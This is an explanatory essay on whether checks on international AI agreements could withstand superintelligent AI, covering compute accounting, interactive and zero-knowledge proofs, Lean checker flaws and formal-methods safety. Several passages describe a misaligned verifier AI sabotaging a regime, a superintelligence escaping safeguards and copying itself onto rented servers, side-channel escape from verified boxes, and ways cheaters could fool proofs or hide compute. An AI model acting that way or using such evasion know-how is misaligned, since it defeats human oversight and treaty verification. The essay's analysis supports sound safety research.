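# Designing verification to withstand superintelligent AI: whether it is futile now, and when to try

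## The claim of futility and what it rests on

Verification is any process that gives one party to an agreement evidence that another party is keeping it. Most people know the practice from nuclear arms control. *If you can't trust, then verify* recounts how, for two decades, American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory X-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Since about 2023, a small group of researchers has asked whether states could check an agreement on artificial intelligence in a similar way. Such an agreement might cap the size of new AI systems, require tests before release, or halt some kinds of development.

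*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is one of the fullest surveys of the available checks. It was published in November 2024 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects advanced AI, built under present conditions, to kill everyone, though the views in it are the authors' own and not MIRI's. Scher and Thiergart judge many checks feasible against today's states. In an appendix, they consider what happens once superintelligence exists, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and conclude that designing checks now to withstand such AI is "likely futile".

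The field takes the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the party whose conduct is in question, and the verifier checks it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the prover may be a company or a government, and the verifier may be a rival government or a third party. Nuclear arms control has used both kinds of verifier. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects on behalf of many states, while the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly. The prover first declares what it owns and what it does with it. The verifier then tests whether the declaration is accurate and complete. Punishing a cheater is a separate job, which the nuclear agency leaves to states.

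Rivals want verification because restraint is dangerous when only one side practises it. Scher and Thiergart observe that the country that develops a powerful AI system gets most of the benefit, while everybody bears the risk of catastrophe, so each country may find it worthwhile to race even if all would prefer that nobody did. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that takes care to keep its AI away from terrorists, or under human control. It still faces the same hazards from less careful states, and it has weakened its own industry. Evidence that rivals are complying makes restraint less risky. Lawfare adds that preventing a war might one day require credible evidence that nobody is building superintelligence, and Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, expect verification to widen the range of risks on which China and the United States can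 cooperate.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) ask for verification that would very probably detect a violation, and do so before the cheater has gained any meaningful advantage. Inspections must also protect secrets, because no government will open its data centres to a rival if doing so reveals its models' weights, the learned numbers that determine what the models can do.

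### Why most proposals watch chips

Most proposals check compute, meaning the chips and chip-hours that developers use to train and run AI models. Uranium inspectors can measure enrichment, but inspectors in a data centre find no physical trace that separates a permitted computation from a prohibited one, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out. The check therefore has to begin with something countable, such as chips, and fewer than twenty plants make the advanced ones. Baker and colleagues found the alternatives worse, because electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up so little room that accounting for them would require far more intrusion.

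The reasoning resembles an audit. Suppose a data centre holds 10,000 chips. In thirty days they can supply 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator declares its workloads, such as training runs or answering users, and the verifier confirms 7 million chip-hours of them, perhaps by re-running a random sample on machines that both sides trust. At most 200,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, so a prohibited training run that needs 3 million did not happen there that month. The verifier must also add up the unexplained chip-hours across sites and months, because a cheater can spread one run over many places. The method fails if the operator owns chips that the verifier doesn't know about. A regime is roughly as strong as the weakest of these steps, since a sensible cheater will exploit that one.

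War on the Rocks calls monitoring training compute the most straightforward option, because data centres and their power sources are visible. Scher and Thiergart are less confident that visibility is enough. By their figures, 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes, and a state could hide a site of that size. Twenty such sites, linked over a network, could do the work of one very large one. They argue that if splitting the work this way added 30% to the cost, a determined state would pay it. They would therefore track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for buildings.

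Compute also becomes a less useful measure of AI capability over time, because algorithms have been getting about three times more efficient every year. A model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 took roughly 1,000 two years later. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that rules on compute can hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor frontier AI while defences catch up.

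The nearest-term proposals are also unfinished. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies log every workload, publish how much compute goes into making AI more capable, and submit the figures to an outside auditor. They argue that, against a company with today's technology, the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that further measures could bring the error down to about 6% when the company is under heavy pressure to cheat.

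### Three adversaries

A check is robust against an adversary if it still works when that adversary tries its best to defeat it. Calling a check robust means very little without saying which adversary it is robust against. People debating superintelligence and verification often don't specify this, and they could mean at least three different adversaries.

One opponent is a state with today's AI, and nearly everything in Scher and Thiergart's report concerns this opponent. They ask the reader to imagine the governments of the United States and China checking each other. Each has physical access to its own chips, spends billions of dollars on AI, and may spend billions more on evading the checks. A small obstacle is useless against such wealth, so they want mechanisms that make cheating orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a prohibited training run take more than a hundred times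 as long. They also accept weaker mechanisms that add up. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is fairly hopeful about verification against this opponent. It starts from deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still finds that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

A state helped by superintelligent AI still seeks a secret advantage and fears exposure. Satellites can still photograph its territory, and it still has officials and engineers who might talk to an inspector, unless the AI has replaced them all. But the AI makes the state more competent, so it can produce better forgeries, look for more weaknesses at once, and build new things faster.

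A superintelligent AI acting for itself differs from a state as an opponent because it is not party to any agreement. The sanctions and other penalties that states use against one another may not affect it. It may be running in the data centre under inspection or on the verifier's own equipment, in which case both the prover and the verifier are its targets and have reason to work together. Scher and Thiergart describe such an AI in one of their imagined futures, where it escapes its safeguards, copies itself onto rented servers and attacks critical infrastructure.

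Security engineers have begun to treat this last adversary separately. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), modelling threats in which an AI attacks the infrastructure that hosts it ranks fifth among the ten areas that leaders from industry, government and civil society judged most cost-effective. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted *SL5 Standard for AI Security* to protect AI laboratories against the most capable states. They class a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, as a distinct kind of insider, but their first draft contains no measures specific to it. They expect the defences against it to overlap substantially with those against foreign states.

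*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) borrows from earlier work a distinction between minimally adversarial settings, where attackers spend little and are very afraid of getting caught, and covertly adversarial ones, where they spend a lot but still want to avoid getting caught. Both kinds of state described above belong in the covertly adversarial class, even though their abilities differ. A superintelligent AI acting for itself might belong there only while it still had something to lose.

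### The argument of the appendix

The case for futility takes up little more than a page in a report of over 140. It begins with the possibility that AI systems will soon contribute substantially to AI research, which would bring better AI systems sooner and speed up the research further. Scher and Thiergart concede that this may look far off, but point out that an ambitious international agreement does too. If states reach an agreement only after expert-level AI exists, they will be relying on checks that people designed before it existed. The report then gives six premises to explain why those checks would probably fail.

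*Attacks become larger and more common.* RAND (2024), an American research organisation, ranked hacking and spying operations in five classes. The top class covers operations comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a single target with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure behind them. Even the most advanced states rarely mount one. Scher and Thiergart argue that with human-expert-level AI, operations of that size could become far more common, while a state's top-priority operation might look more like 100,000 AIs at or above the level of human experts.

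The figure of 100,000 is based on the fact that training a leading model takes far more chips than running one copy, so whoever could afford the training can afterwards run a great many copies. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, the essay the appendix cites here, makes the general point that the more expensive an AI is to train, the more copies the same budget can run in parallel.

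The number of attacks matters as well as their size. RAND scored each method of attack by the chance that a single operation using it succeeds, and warned that the combined chance is higher when many operations try. If one attempt in twenty works and the attempts are independent, twenty attempts give a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, that at least one gets through. Institutions may be as secure as they are today partly because few people are able to attack them. The 64% figure does not account for the consequences of a failed attempt for the attacker, which may be serious for a state that fears exposure.

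*Hardware is slow to replace.* Several of the strongest proposals build the check into AI chips or add it beside them. Scher and Thiergart allow one to three years for the add-on version and two to five for new chips, counting the time until the new ones make up most of the world's stock. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least mature. The hardware in place when superintelligence arrives will be designed around a guess, made several years earlier, about what an attacker can do.

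*Trusted cryptography may break.* Ciphers and digital signatures are among the most trusted parts of a verification system today. Quantum computers threaten some of them. Cryptographers have designed replacements, but the appendix raises the possibility that whatever comes after quantum computers will defeat those too.

Counting chips works because only a few plants can make advanced ones. A superintelligent AI might invent another way to make them, and monitors at the existing plants would miss chips made that way.

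*The verifier's AI may be misaligned.* A verifier who cannot keep up with an AI-assisted cheater will want AI assistance too. If that AI is misaligned, it may sabotage the regime whenever doing so serves its goals. This is the only premise that requires an AI acting on its own goals, since a state with a perfectly obedient superintelligence could make all the others true.

*Decades of progress may fall within months.* If twenty years of progress at today's pace took six months, a fortyfold acceleration, a two-year hardware redesign would lag the attacker by the equivalent of eighty years. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why this premise strengthens the one about hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines two obstacles to such a speed-up. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training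 each new model may take months. The paper concludes that both would slow progress, but that both have plausible workarounds.

When the report appeared, AI that does a substantial share of AI research was still a forecast. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues named a laboratory "approaching fully automated AI R&D" as a primary use for their standard. They cited OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a remark by the head of Anthropic that AI might be only a year or two from building its own successors unaided. Superintelligence does not yet exist, but the expert-level systems the argument starts from are much closer than they were in 2024.

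### What the authors set against it

On the same page of the appendix, Scher and Thiergart offer a partial reply, which is that advanced AI may be dual-use, helping the defence as well as the attack. The verifier can update some mechanisms as the threat changes, and can use AI to strengthen them. Their example is the testing of AI models, where automated researchers might get better at drawing out abilities that a model does not readily show. Some hardware proposals aim at the same flexibility. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would sit with the AI chips and act as a trusted third party between states. They would be programmable and updateable, so that the rules could change after installation. Scher and Thiergart do not discuss whether updates could arrive fast enough to matter, but they note that many mechanisms depend on hardware that nobody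 can replace quickly. They also say that AI help may fail for the reason already given, that the AI itself may be disloyal.

The report's other reply is that several incomplete checks can make an effective regime when used together. Its conclusion repeats that its mechanisms are unlikely to be robust to superintelligence, but warns against letting the perfect be the enemy of the good. Wasil and colleagues make the same case by comparing checks to slices of Swiss cheese, with each slice covering the holes in the one before. The comparison assumes that the checks have different weaknesses. That assumption would fail against an adversary clever enough to find a way past every check, though a state with today's AI may well not be that clever.

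Scher and Thiergart also want the work to start soon. They estimate that, with government backing, minimal versions of many mechanisms could exist within months and more robust ones within a few years, but a government that waits for a catastrophe may not have those years. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language restatement of the report, lists the "novel threat landscape" created by highly capable AI among the problems that research should take on now. This is slightly at odds with "likely futile", but the two are consistent if the research is meant to cover the period before superintelligence and the futility applies only once superintelligence exists.

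The claim also applies only if superintelligent AI exists while inspectors are at work. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research. If such an agreement kept anyone from building superintelligent AI, inspectors would face less capable adversaries for as long as it held.

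### Three readings of "futile"

A plan can be futile because its aim is impossible, because nobody can yet say what achieving it would involve, or because the effort would do more good elsewhere. The appendix does not specify which of these it means, and the six premises do not all support the same one.

One version of the claim is that robust verification is impossible in principle, so no design, at any date, would hold against a superintelligent opponent. The premises about cryptography and disloyal guards come closest to supporting this. If every cipher and signature were broken, and no AI able to guard the regime could be trusted, a verifier would lose its two most powerful tools. But the appendix says only that these things may happen, and an inspector could still count chips by hand if they did. The premise about larger attacks doesn't establish impossibility either, since a hundredfold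 increase in attackers makes defence harder but doesn't show that no defence exists. Scher and Thiergart also write that a world with superintelligence will need new mechanisms, which suggests they think some could work.

A weaker claim is that the task cannot be specified today. An engineer who designs a lock needs some idea of the burglar's tools. The premise that decades of progress may happen within months implies that nobody has such an idea here. The premise about new ways of making chips is an example, since nobody can post a monitor at a kind of factory that no one has yet imagined. Part of the cryptography premise also supports this claim, because "whatever comes after" quantum computers does not name a threat that anyone can analyse. The authors say outright that the possibilities are hard to spell out. Their text supports this reading best, but the claim fails wherever a designer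 does not need to know what the opponent can do, either because a check holds against an opponent of any ability or because some physical or mathematical limit binds every opponent.

On the remaining reading, robust design is possible today but a poor use of effort. The counterweight becomes an argument for futility here, because if AI will soon be able to design better checks than people can, much of what people design now will be wasted. In one of the report's imagined futures, a superintelligence replaces the report's ideas with much better ones, but winning trust, settling the politics and doing development work that has to happen in sequence remain slow. The slow replacement of hardware is a reason not to fill the world's data centres with devices that will soon be obsolete, but it is equally a reason to begin early, because a design that takes five years to install is no use to anyone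 who starts when the need is already plain. Whether effort now is wasted therefore depends on which parts of a verification regime a later and better designer could replace quickly, and on whether anybody could trust that designer.

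## Proofs that a weak checker can trust from a stronger prover

A designer may be able to build a check that works against an opponent whose abilities the designer cannot predict. Theoretical computer scientists have had such checks since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a verifier with an ordinary computer questions a prover who may have unlimited computing power. The verifier accepts a false claim only with a small probability, which can be calculated in advance.

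A simple version of such a proof needs no computer. A colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green. She holds one in each hand, shows them to him, then puts her hands behind her back and decides at random whether to swap the balls. She shows them again and asks him whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, he answers correctly every time. If both balls are the same colour, he has to guess, and his chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. A more intelligent friend would do no better, because he couldn't see the swap and the balls look the same either way.

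### What counts as an interactive proof

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff set out the general idea in 1985, in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. Their verifier can make random choices and has to finish in polynomial time, which means that the work grows like some fixed power of the claim's length, such as its square, and does not double with every added symbol. The two parties exchange messages, and then the verifier accepts or rejects. The protocol is an interactive proof if it meets two conditions:

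- *Completeness.* If the claim is true, a prover who follows the protocol convinces the verifier with high probability.
- *Soundness.* If the claim is false, no prover, whatever its strategy, convinces the verifier with more than some fixed probability, the soundness error.

Textbooks often allow a soundness error as large as 1/3, because repetition shrinks it. If honest provers always pass, a verifier can run the protocol twenty times with fresh random choices, reject if any run fails, and bring the error below one in three billion.

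The soundness condition covers every possible prover, including ones that nobody has imagined, so Scher and Thiergart's worry that designers cannot foresee an attacker's abilities does not apply to this kind of check. The value of such a check depends on how many useful claims it can handle.

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This theorem is known as IP = PSPACE. One such problem is working out who wins from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size, if both sides play perfectly. With every known method, a computer working alone may have to examine a number of lines of play that grows exponentially with the size of the board. A prover who has somehow done that work can convince a verifier with only a laptop that the result is correct.

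### The sum-check protocol, step by step

Shamir's proof builds on a protocol that Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had found shortly before. The protocol checks claims about the sum of a polynomial g over every combination of 0s and 1s for its variables. With 40 variables, the sum has 2⁴⁰ terms, about a trillion. The verifier has to check the claimed total but has time to evaluate g at only one point.

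A small example shows how this is possible. All arithmetic is modulo 97, so only the remainder after division by 97 counts. Let g(x,y) = 2xy + x + 3y. The four terms are g(0,0) = 0, g(0,1) = 3, g(1,0) = 1 and g(1,1) = 6, and the prover correctly claims that they add up to 10.

1. The prover leaves the first variable open, adds up over the second, and sends the result, g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 4X + 3.
2. The verifier sets X to 0 and to 1 and adds: 3 + 7 = 10, which matches the claim. She then picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 5, and computes 4·5 + 3 = 23. The prover now has to show that g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 23.
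3. The prover sends g(5,Y) = 13Y + 5.
4. The verifier checks that 5 + 18 = 23, picks another random number, say 7, and computes 13·7 + 5 = 96.
5. She works out g(5,7) herself: 70 + 5 + 21 = 96. The two agree, and she accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 11. The honest line, 4X + 3, would fail the verifier's first check because it gives 10, so the prover has to send a different line. It might send 5X + 3, which gives 3 + 8 = 11. The verifier picks 5 and computes 28, where the true value is 23. The prover must now defend the false claim that g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 28, so it sends 18Y + 5, which gives 5 + 23 = 28. The verifier picks 7 and gets 131, which is 34 modulo 97. She then computes g(5,7) herself, gets 96 instead of 34, and rejects the claim.

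The prover could have chosen other false lines, but none would have helped much. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and this remains true modulo a prime. A false line therefore agrees with the true one at no more than one of the 97 numbers the verifier might pick. If she picks that number, the claim left to check is true, and the prover can answer honestly from then on. This can happen in either round, so the soundness error is at most 2/97, or about 2%.

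Choosing a larger prime can make the error as small as desired. The error is at most vd/p, where v is the number of variables, d is the highest power to which any variable is raised, and p is the prime. If p is 2⁶¹ − 1, which ordinary computers handle easily, the example's error drops below one in 10¹⁸. For the sum with a trillion terms, the error is still below one in 10¹⁶, and the verifier needs only forty rounds of simple arithmetic and one evaluation of g.

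The prover gains nothing from understanding all of this perfectly unless it can foresee the verifier's picks. A prover that knew the verifier would pick 5 could send 47X + 79. Modulo 97, this line passes the first check with a sum of 11, and at X = 5 it gives 23, the true value, so the verifier would accept the false claim. The verifier therefore has to trust her source of random numbers and the computer on which she does her sums, and a superintelligent cheater would attack those instead of the algebra.

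Shamir's theorem also allows the honest prover far more computing than any real prover has. In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum adapted sum-check to claims about ordinary computations that split well into parallel steps, which made the prover's work feasible. Training and running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers, and Rūsiņš Freivalds introduced an even simpler check for this in 1977. To test whether A times B equals C, the verifier picks a random column of numbers r, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. For tables of 10,000 by 10,000, the ordinary method of multiplying takes a trillion multiplications and the check takes 300 million. With arithmetic modulo p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, whoever produced it.

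### Keeping the weights secret

Freivalds' verifier has to hold the tables, which for an AI model would include its weights, and no government will give those to a rival. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's paper also introduced a way around this problem, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier of a claim and reveals nothing else. By their definition, a proof reveals nothing else if the verifier could have produced the whole conversation alone. The colour-blind woman knows when she swapped the balls, so she could write out twenty rounds of questions and correct answers without her friend. She therefore learns from his answers only that the colours differ.

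In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that every claim with a short conventional proof also has a zero-knowledge proof, as long as secure encryption exists. That condition is a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that some mathematical problem has no fast solution, and an adversary far better at mathematics might refute it. Designers can choose whether soundness or secrecy would fail in that case. They can make soundness unconditional and let secrecy depend on the assumption. If an AI breaks the assumption ten years later, anyone who recorded the conversation may learn the secret, but nobody will have proved a falsehood. They can instead make secrecy unconditional and let soundness depend on the assumption. Cryptographers call these protocols arguments rather than proofs. A prover who can break the assumption during the conversation can make the verifier accept a false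 claim. Arguments are therefore the weaker tool against a superintelligent cheater, though a state that worries more about its secrets than about its rival's honesty might still prefer them.

Practical systems are nearly all arguments, partly because they use short commitments. To prove something about secret weights, the prover first hands over a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of the weights. The weights may fill terabytes and the fingerprint 32 bytes, so a vast number of different models must share each fingerprint. Nobody today can find two models with the same fingerprint, but a prover with unlimited computing power could, and could switch models after committing. To rule this out, the commitment would have to be about as long as the weights.

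The other reason is convenience. Most systems drop the conversation so that anyone can check the finished proof later. The prover instead derives the "random" picks from its own messages with a hash function, a standard scrambling routine. In the sum-check example with the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, a cheating prover facing a live verifier gets one attempt, with odds worse than one in 10¹⁸, and failure exposes it. A prover that derives its own picks can privately try one false line after another until it gets a pick that lets the lie pass. Ten thousand chips testing ten billion lines a second each would need about six hours. Designers compensate by using much larger numbers. Treaty inspectors are often in the room anyway, and an inspector who rolls dice there gets protection that does not depend on the speed of the cheater's chips.

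The main obstacle to using these methods on large models has been computing time. Zero-knowledge proofs of inference, the running of a trained model, have historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than the inference itself. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting organised by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, where Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois explained how several groups have narrowed this gap in the past two years. Proofs that keep pace with frontier models now look plausible within years. Other groups are trying to extend the method to prove how much computation went into training, which would matter more to a treaty but is at an earlier stage.

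### Lean and the mathematics that AI wrote

Interactive proofs suit claims about calculations, while a proof checker can check a proof of anything that people can state in a formal logic, without exchanging messages with the prover. The best known proof checker is Lean, which dates from 2013 and was designed by Leonardo de Moura. The user writes a statement and a proof in Lean's language, and a program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura (2026) notes that the kernel is small and that users can export a proof to check it with an independent program. If the kernel is correct, a proof it accepts is valid even if a dishonest person or a superintelligence wrote it.

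Mathematicians wanted such a tool before AI made it urgent. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally check every result their work relies on. Then AI systems began to produce mathematics faster than people could read it. Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon used a Lean proof that ChatGPT wrote to settle a problem for which Paul Erdős had offered $1,000. Willison's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports on ten results that OpenAI released with Lean versions around the start of August. Each concerned a problem whose main question had seen no progress for at least ten years, and each cost under $2,000 in computing at list prices. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026)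 notes that the company stated its results fully in Lean.

This is very close to the situation verification has to handle. A prover that is stronger than its audience in the relevant respect produces claims that few people could check by hand, and a fairly simple program checks them. This works, but people still have to read the statement being proved, which is harder than it sounds. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a post from the Xena Project, gives an example from May 2026. ChatGPT had produced a counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős, and the company Logical Intelligence automatically translated the whole paper into Lean. Lean certified that the counterexample follows from a deep theorem of number theory, which Lean did not check. Nobody had cheated, but a reader who saw only the green tick would have thought Lean had verified the whole argument.

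One remedy is to settle what is to be proved before the prover starts. Rute (2025) recommends "challenge files", in which people write the theorem and leave the proof blank. A tool named Comparator then checks whether a submitted proof proves exactly that theorem. Rute adds that people may write the challenge incorrectly. Treaty negotiators would also have to write the statement correctly, with much more at stake and a counterpart who might gain from a subtle mistake.

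### Flaws in the checker

In July 2026 Lean's kernel failed twice. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a notice from the organisation that maintains Lean, reports a flaw that Patrick Hulin found with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The flaw let a malicious program running alongside the kernel make it accept any statement. The damage was small because such a program could already do this in cruder ways, and Comparator was not affected.

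Three days after that notice, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you halve a number when it is even, triple it and add one when it is odd, and keep going, you always end up at 1. Lean accepted the disproof, although it was wrong. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows, and the maintainers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. Comparator gave no protection this time. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that Nanoda, a separate checker, also accepted the false proof. According to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Nanoda did not share Lean's bug but had an unrelated one, and Kumar's proof exploited both.

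Two checkers with different bugs protect well against honest mistakes, which are unlikely to get past both, but a single malicious proof got past this pair. That should worry anyone who hopes to get security by stacking independent checks. If a person with AI assistance could fool two checkers in 2026, a superintelligence could presumably fool several more.

The software around a kernel adds further vulnerabilities. Some Lean proofs rely partly on compiled code, so the reader must also trust the compiler and its libraries. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed how an error in a routine for splitting text could be used to make Lean display a tiny, nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. The security firm found the error while using GPT-5.6 to review code. *Who watches the watchers* reports that an automated tester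 fed many inputs to an archive program that came with Lean proofs and found two flaws. One was a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which a crafted 156-byte file could trigger. The other was in a part that reads archive files and could be used to crash the program.

All of these were faults in particular programs, which programmers can repair, and no one found a flaw in the underlying logic. A checker is also unusually well suited to being proved correct, because it is small and its job is exactly defined. In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Kumar and Thomas Sewell proved the correctness of Candle, a checker in a different family from Lean, down to the machine code that the processor runs. Anyone who wants a checker to withstand superintelligence would do better to start from something like Candle than from Lean as it stood in July, but would still have to trust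 the processor.

### Attempts to prove whole AI systems safe

If a weak checker can trust proofs from a much stronger prover, perhaps people could demand proofs of everything that matters about advanced AI. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building AI systems that provably meet requirements set by humans, which they call the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. Nobody would need to understand the AI. Operators would demand a safety proof for each action that an inscrutable system recommends, and refuse to carry out the action without one. This requires people to describe the relevant parts of the world formally, which Tegmark and Omohundro believe is possible for physical, digital and even social systems.

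*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, turned the idea into a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Developers would have to supply such evidence themselves above some level of risk, much as builders of other safety-critical systems do.

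Whether a valid proof ensures safety then depends on the model and the specification. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* compares formal verification with the way structural engineers calculate loads on a bridge, but observes that its proponents hope for far more, including strong proofs and formal guarantees. Engineers use a model to estimate a tolerance, then add a margin because the model is imperfect. A proof has no such margin, so if a premise about the world is false, the conclusion may be false too, even if the reasoning is valid.

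*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a post by someone who works on formal verification, points out that a proof rules out any mismatch between a program and its specification, but not between the specification and the world. For example, a perfect proof that an electronic lock's software moves the bolt only for the right code doesn't stop a burglar from unscrewing the hinges. Computers have a similar weakness in side channels, which are physical traces such as power use or timing that reveal what a program is doing. The author thinks a superintelligence of arbitrary ability could probably use them to get out of a formally verified box. Human values are even harder to specify than hardware, and a powerful optimiser would exploit any formula that only roughly captured them.

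The same post calls proving trained neural networks correct a "nonstarter". Its main evidence is a 2024 attempt by Gross and colleagues, who obtained proofs about very small networks on a toy problem. The computation required grew almost with the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width would require nearly eight times as much. However, *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, a June 2026 keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, presented methods that certify properties such as secure code generation and the risk of catastrophic conversations. The speaker claims that these methods generalise better than benchmarks and red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures. That would be useful, but it is a much weaker result than a proof that a model is safe.

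A reply in the comments under *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, evidently by Omohundro, says that engineers need to design systems so that their safety can be verified, and should not expect to prove things about whatever happens to exist. This answers a common objection from the halting problem, the theorem that no program can decide for every other program whether it ever stops. Engineers don't need to decide this for every program, because they can write ones whose behaviour is easy to prove and discard the rest. *Provably Safe AI* extends the plan to hardware, with physical designs whose safety follows from mathematical physics, and expects AI to do most of the proving. It reported that many researchers thought AI would prove theorems as well as people with doctorates in about two years.

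The forecast about theorem proving has held up very well, but better theorem proving helps more with software than with the physical world. Nobody chooses how a piece of metal fatigues or which signals a chip leaks in the way that a programmer chooses a program. An AI that is brilliant at proofs can derive the consequences of a physical premise, but someone still has to measure whether the premise is true. Under a treaty, inspectors would have to make those measurements in a building that belongs to the party they suspect.

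### Where the work stands

Safeguarded AI, the largest public programme in this area, has changed course. ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, published its plan for the programme in early 2024, and work began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. It aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had abandoned a competition to fund a specialised AI team because general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway.

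By May 2026 the programme had a new director and a more modest political aim. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The £18 million set aside for training specialised AI has gone to tools for writing and checking proofs, with first applications in cybersecurity. This work has a good precedent in DARPA, the American defence research agency, which a decade ago put formally verified software into real machines, including a helicopter that carries people. The software withstood sustained attack by professional testers. Ammann expects AI to lower the cost of such work, which has historically risen steeply with the size of the system. As proofs become cheap, trust "concentrates into the specs", so part of the programme now develops ways for people to examine specifications and hidden assumptions.

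The newsletter on Guaranteed Safe AI also changed its name to *Can we secure AI with formal methods* in late 2025 and began to focus more explicitly on security. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a RAND-funded project to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux operating system with AI assistance. The lines handle the opening exchange of WireGuard, which encrypts network connections. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes buildings designed from scratch to protect AI models from the most capable states, with one-way data links and formally verified protocols between zones. The drawbacks include limited connectivity and software that operators cannot freely change.

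Verifying AI agreements requires components of this kind, such as a monitoring device whose program provably releases only the permitted figures. Efforts to prove that an AI system itself is safe have fared worse. NIST, the American standards agency, presents the mathematical argument in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026) as support for continuously monitoring AI systems and updating their defences. On that view, a single certificate issued before deployment would not be enough.

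### Which treaty claims are mathematical

MIRI's plain-language summary says that the parties to an agreement need to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AI systems can do. Proofs mainly help the parties check how the chips are used, and they do this only partly.

| Claim by the prover | What a proof can settle | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| This answer came from the model that inspectors tested | The tested weights turn this input into this output | Users receive answers from that model and no other |
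| This model took no more than the permitted amount of training | The declared steps lead from a random starting point to these weights, and number so many | No undeclared computation contributed |
| This monitoring device releases only permitted data | The device's program meets its specification | The device runs that program and has no side channel |
| We have no undeclared chips | The declared stock adds up | No other chips exist |
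| This model cannot help anyone build a weapon | Very little, for want of a formal definition | Tests by experts |
| Nobody here is doing banned research | Nothing | Interviews, documents and whistleblowers |

Even a mathematical statement about a training run has to specify the order of additions and the rounding, because AI chips can give slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. It also has to cover the training data. A state could secretly train a huge model, have it write a large body of text, and then train a small, declared model on that text. Every declared step would be genuine and the declared total would be within the limit, even though much of the computation behind the small model took place elsewhere.

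Claims that something is absent are the hardest to prove. A proof that one calculation happened doesn't show whether others did, and a treaty that limits AI consists largely of promises not to do things. Some of these promises concern people more than machines. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how states could check a ban on research into better AI algorithms. Scientists can do some of this research in a notebook, which proofs about computation don't cover.

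A valid proof can also be about the wrong system. Ammann notes that someone who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. For a treaty, a person or a trusted instrument has to connect the numbers in the proof to a particular rack of chips. An adversary who cannot fake the proof will try to fake that connection, for instance by proving true statements about one machine while another does the forbidden work.

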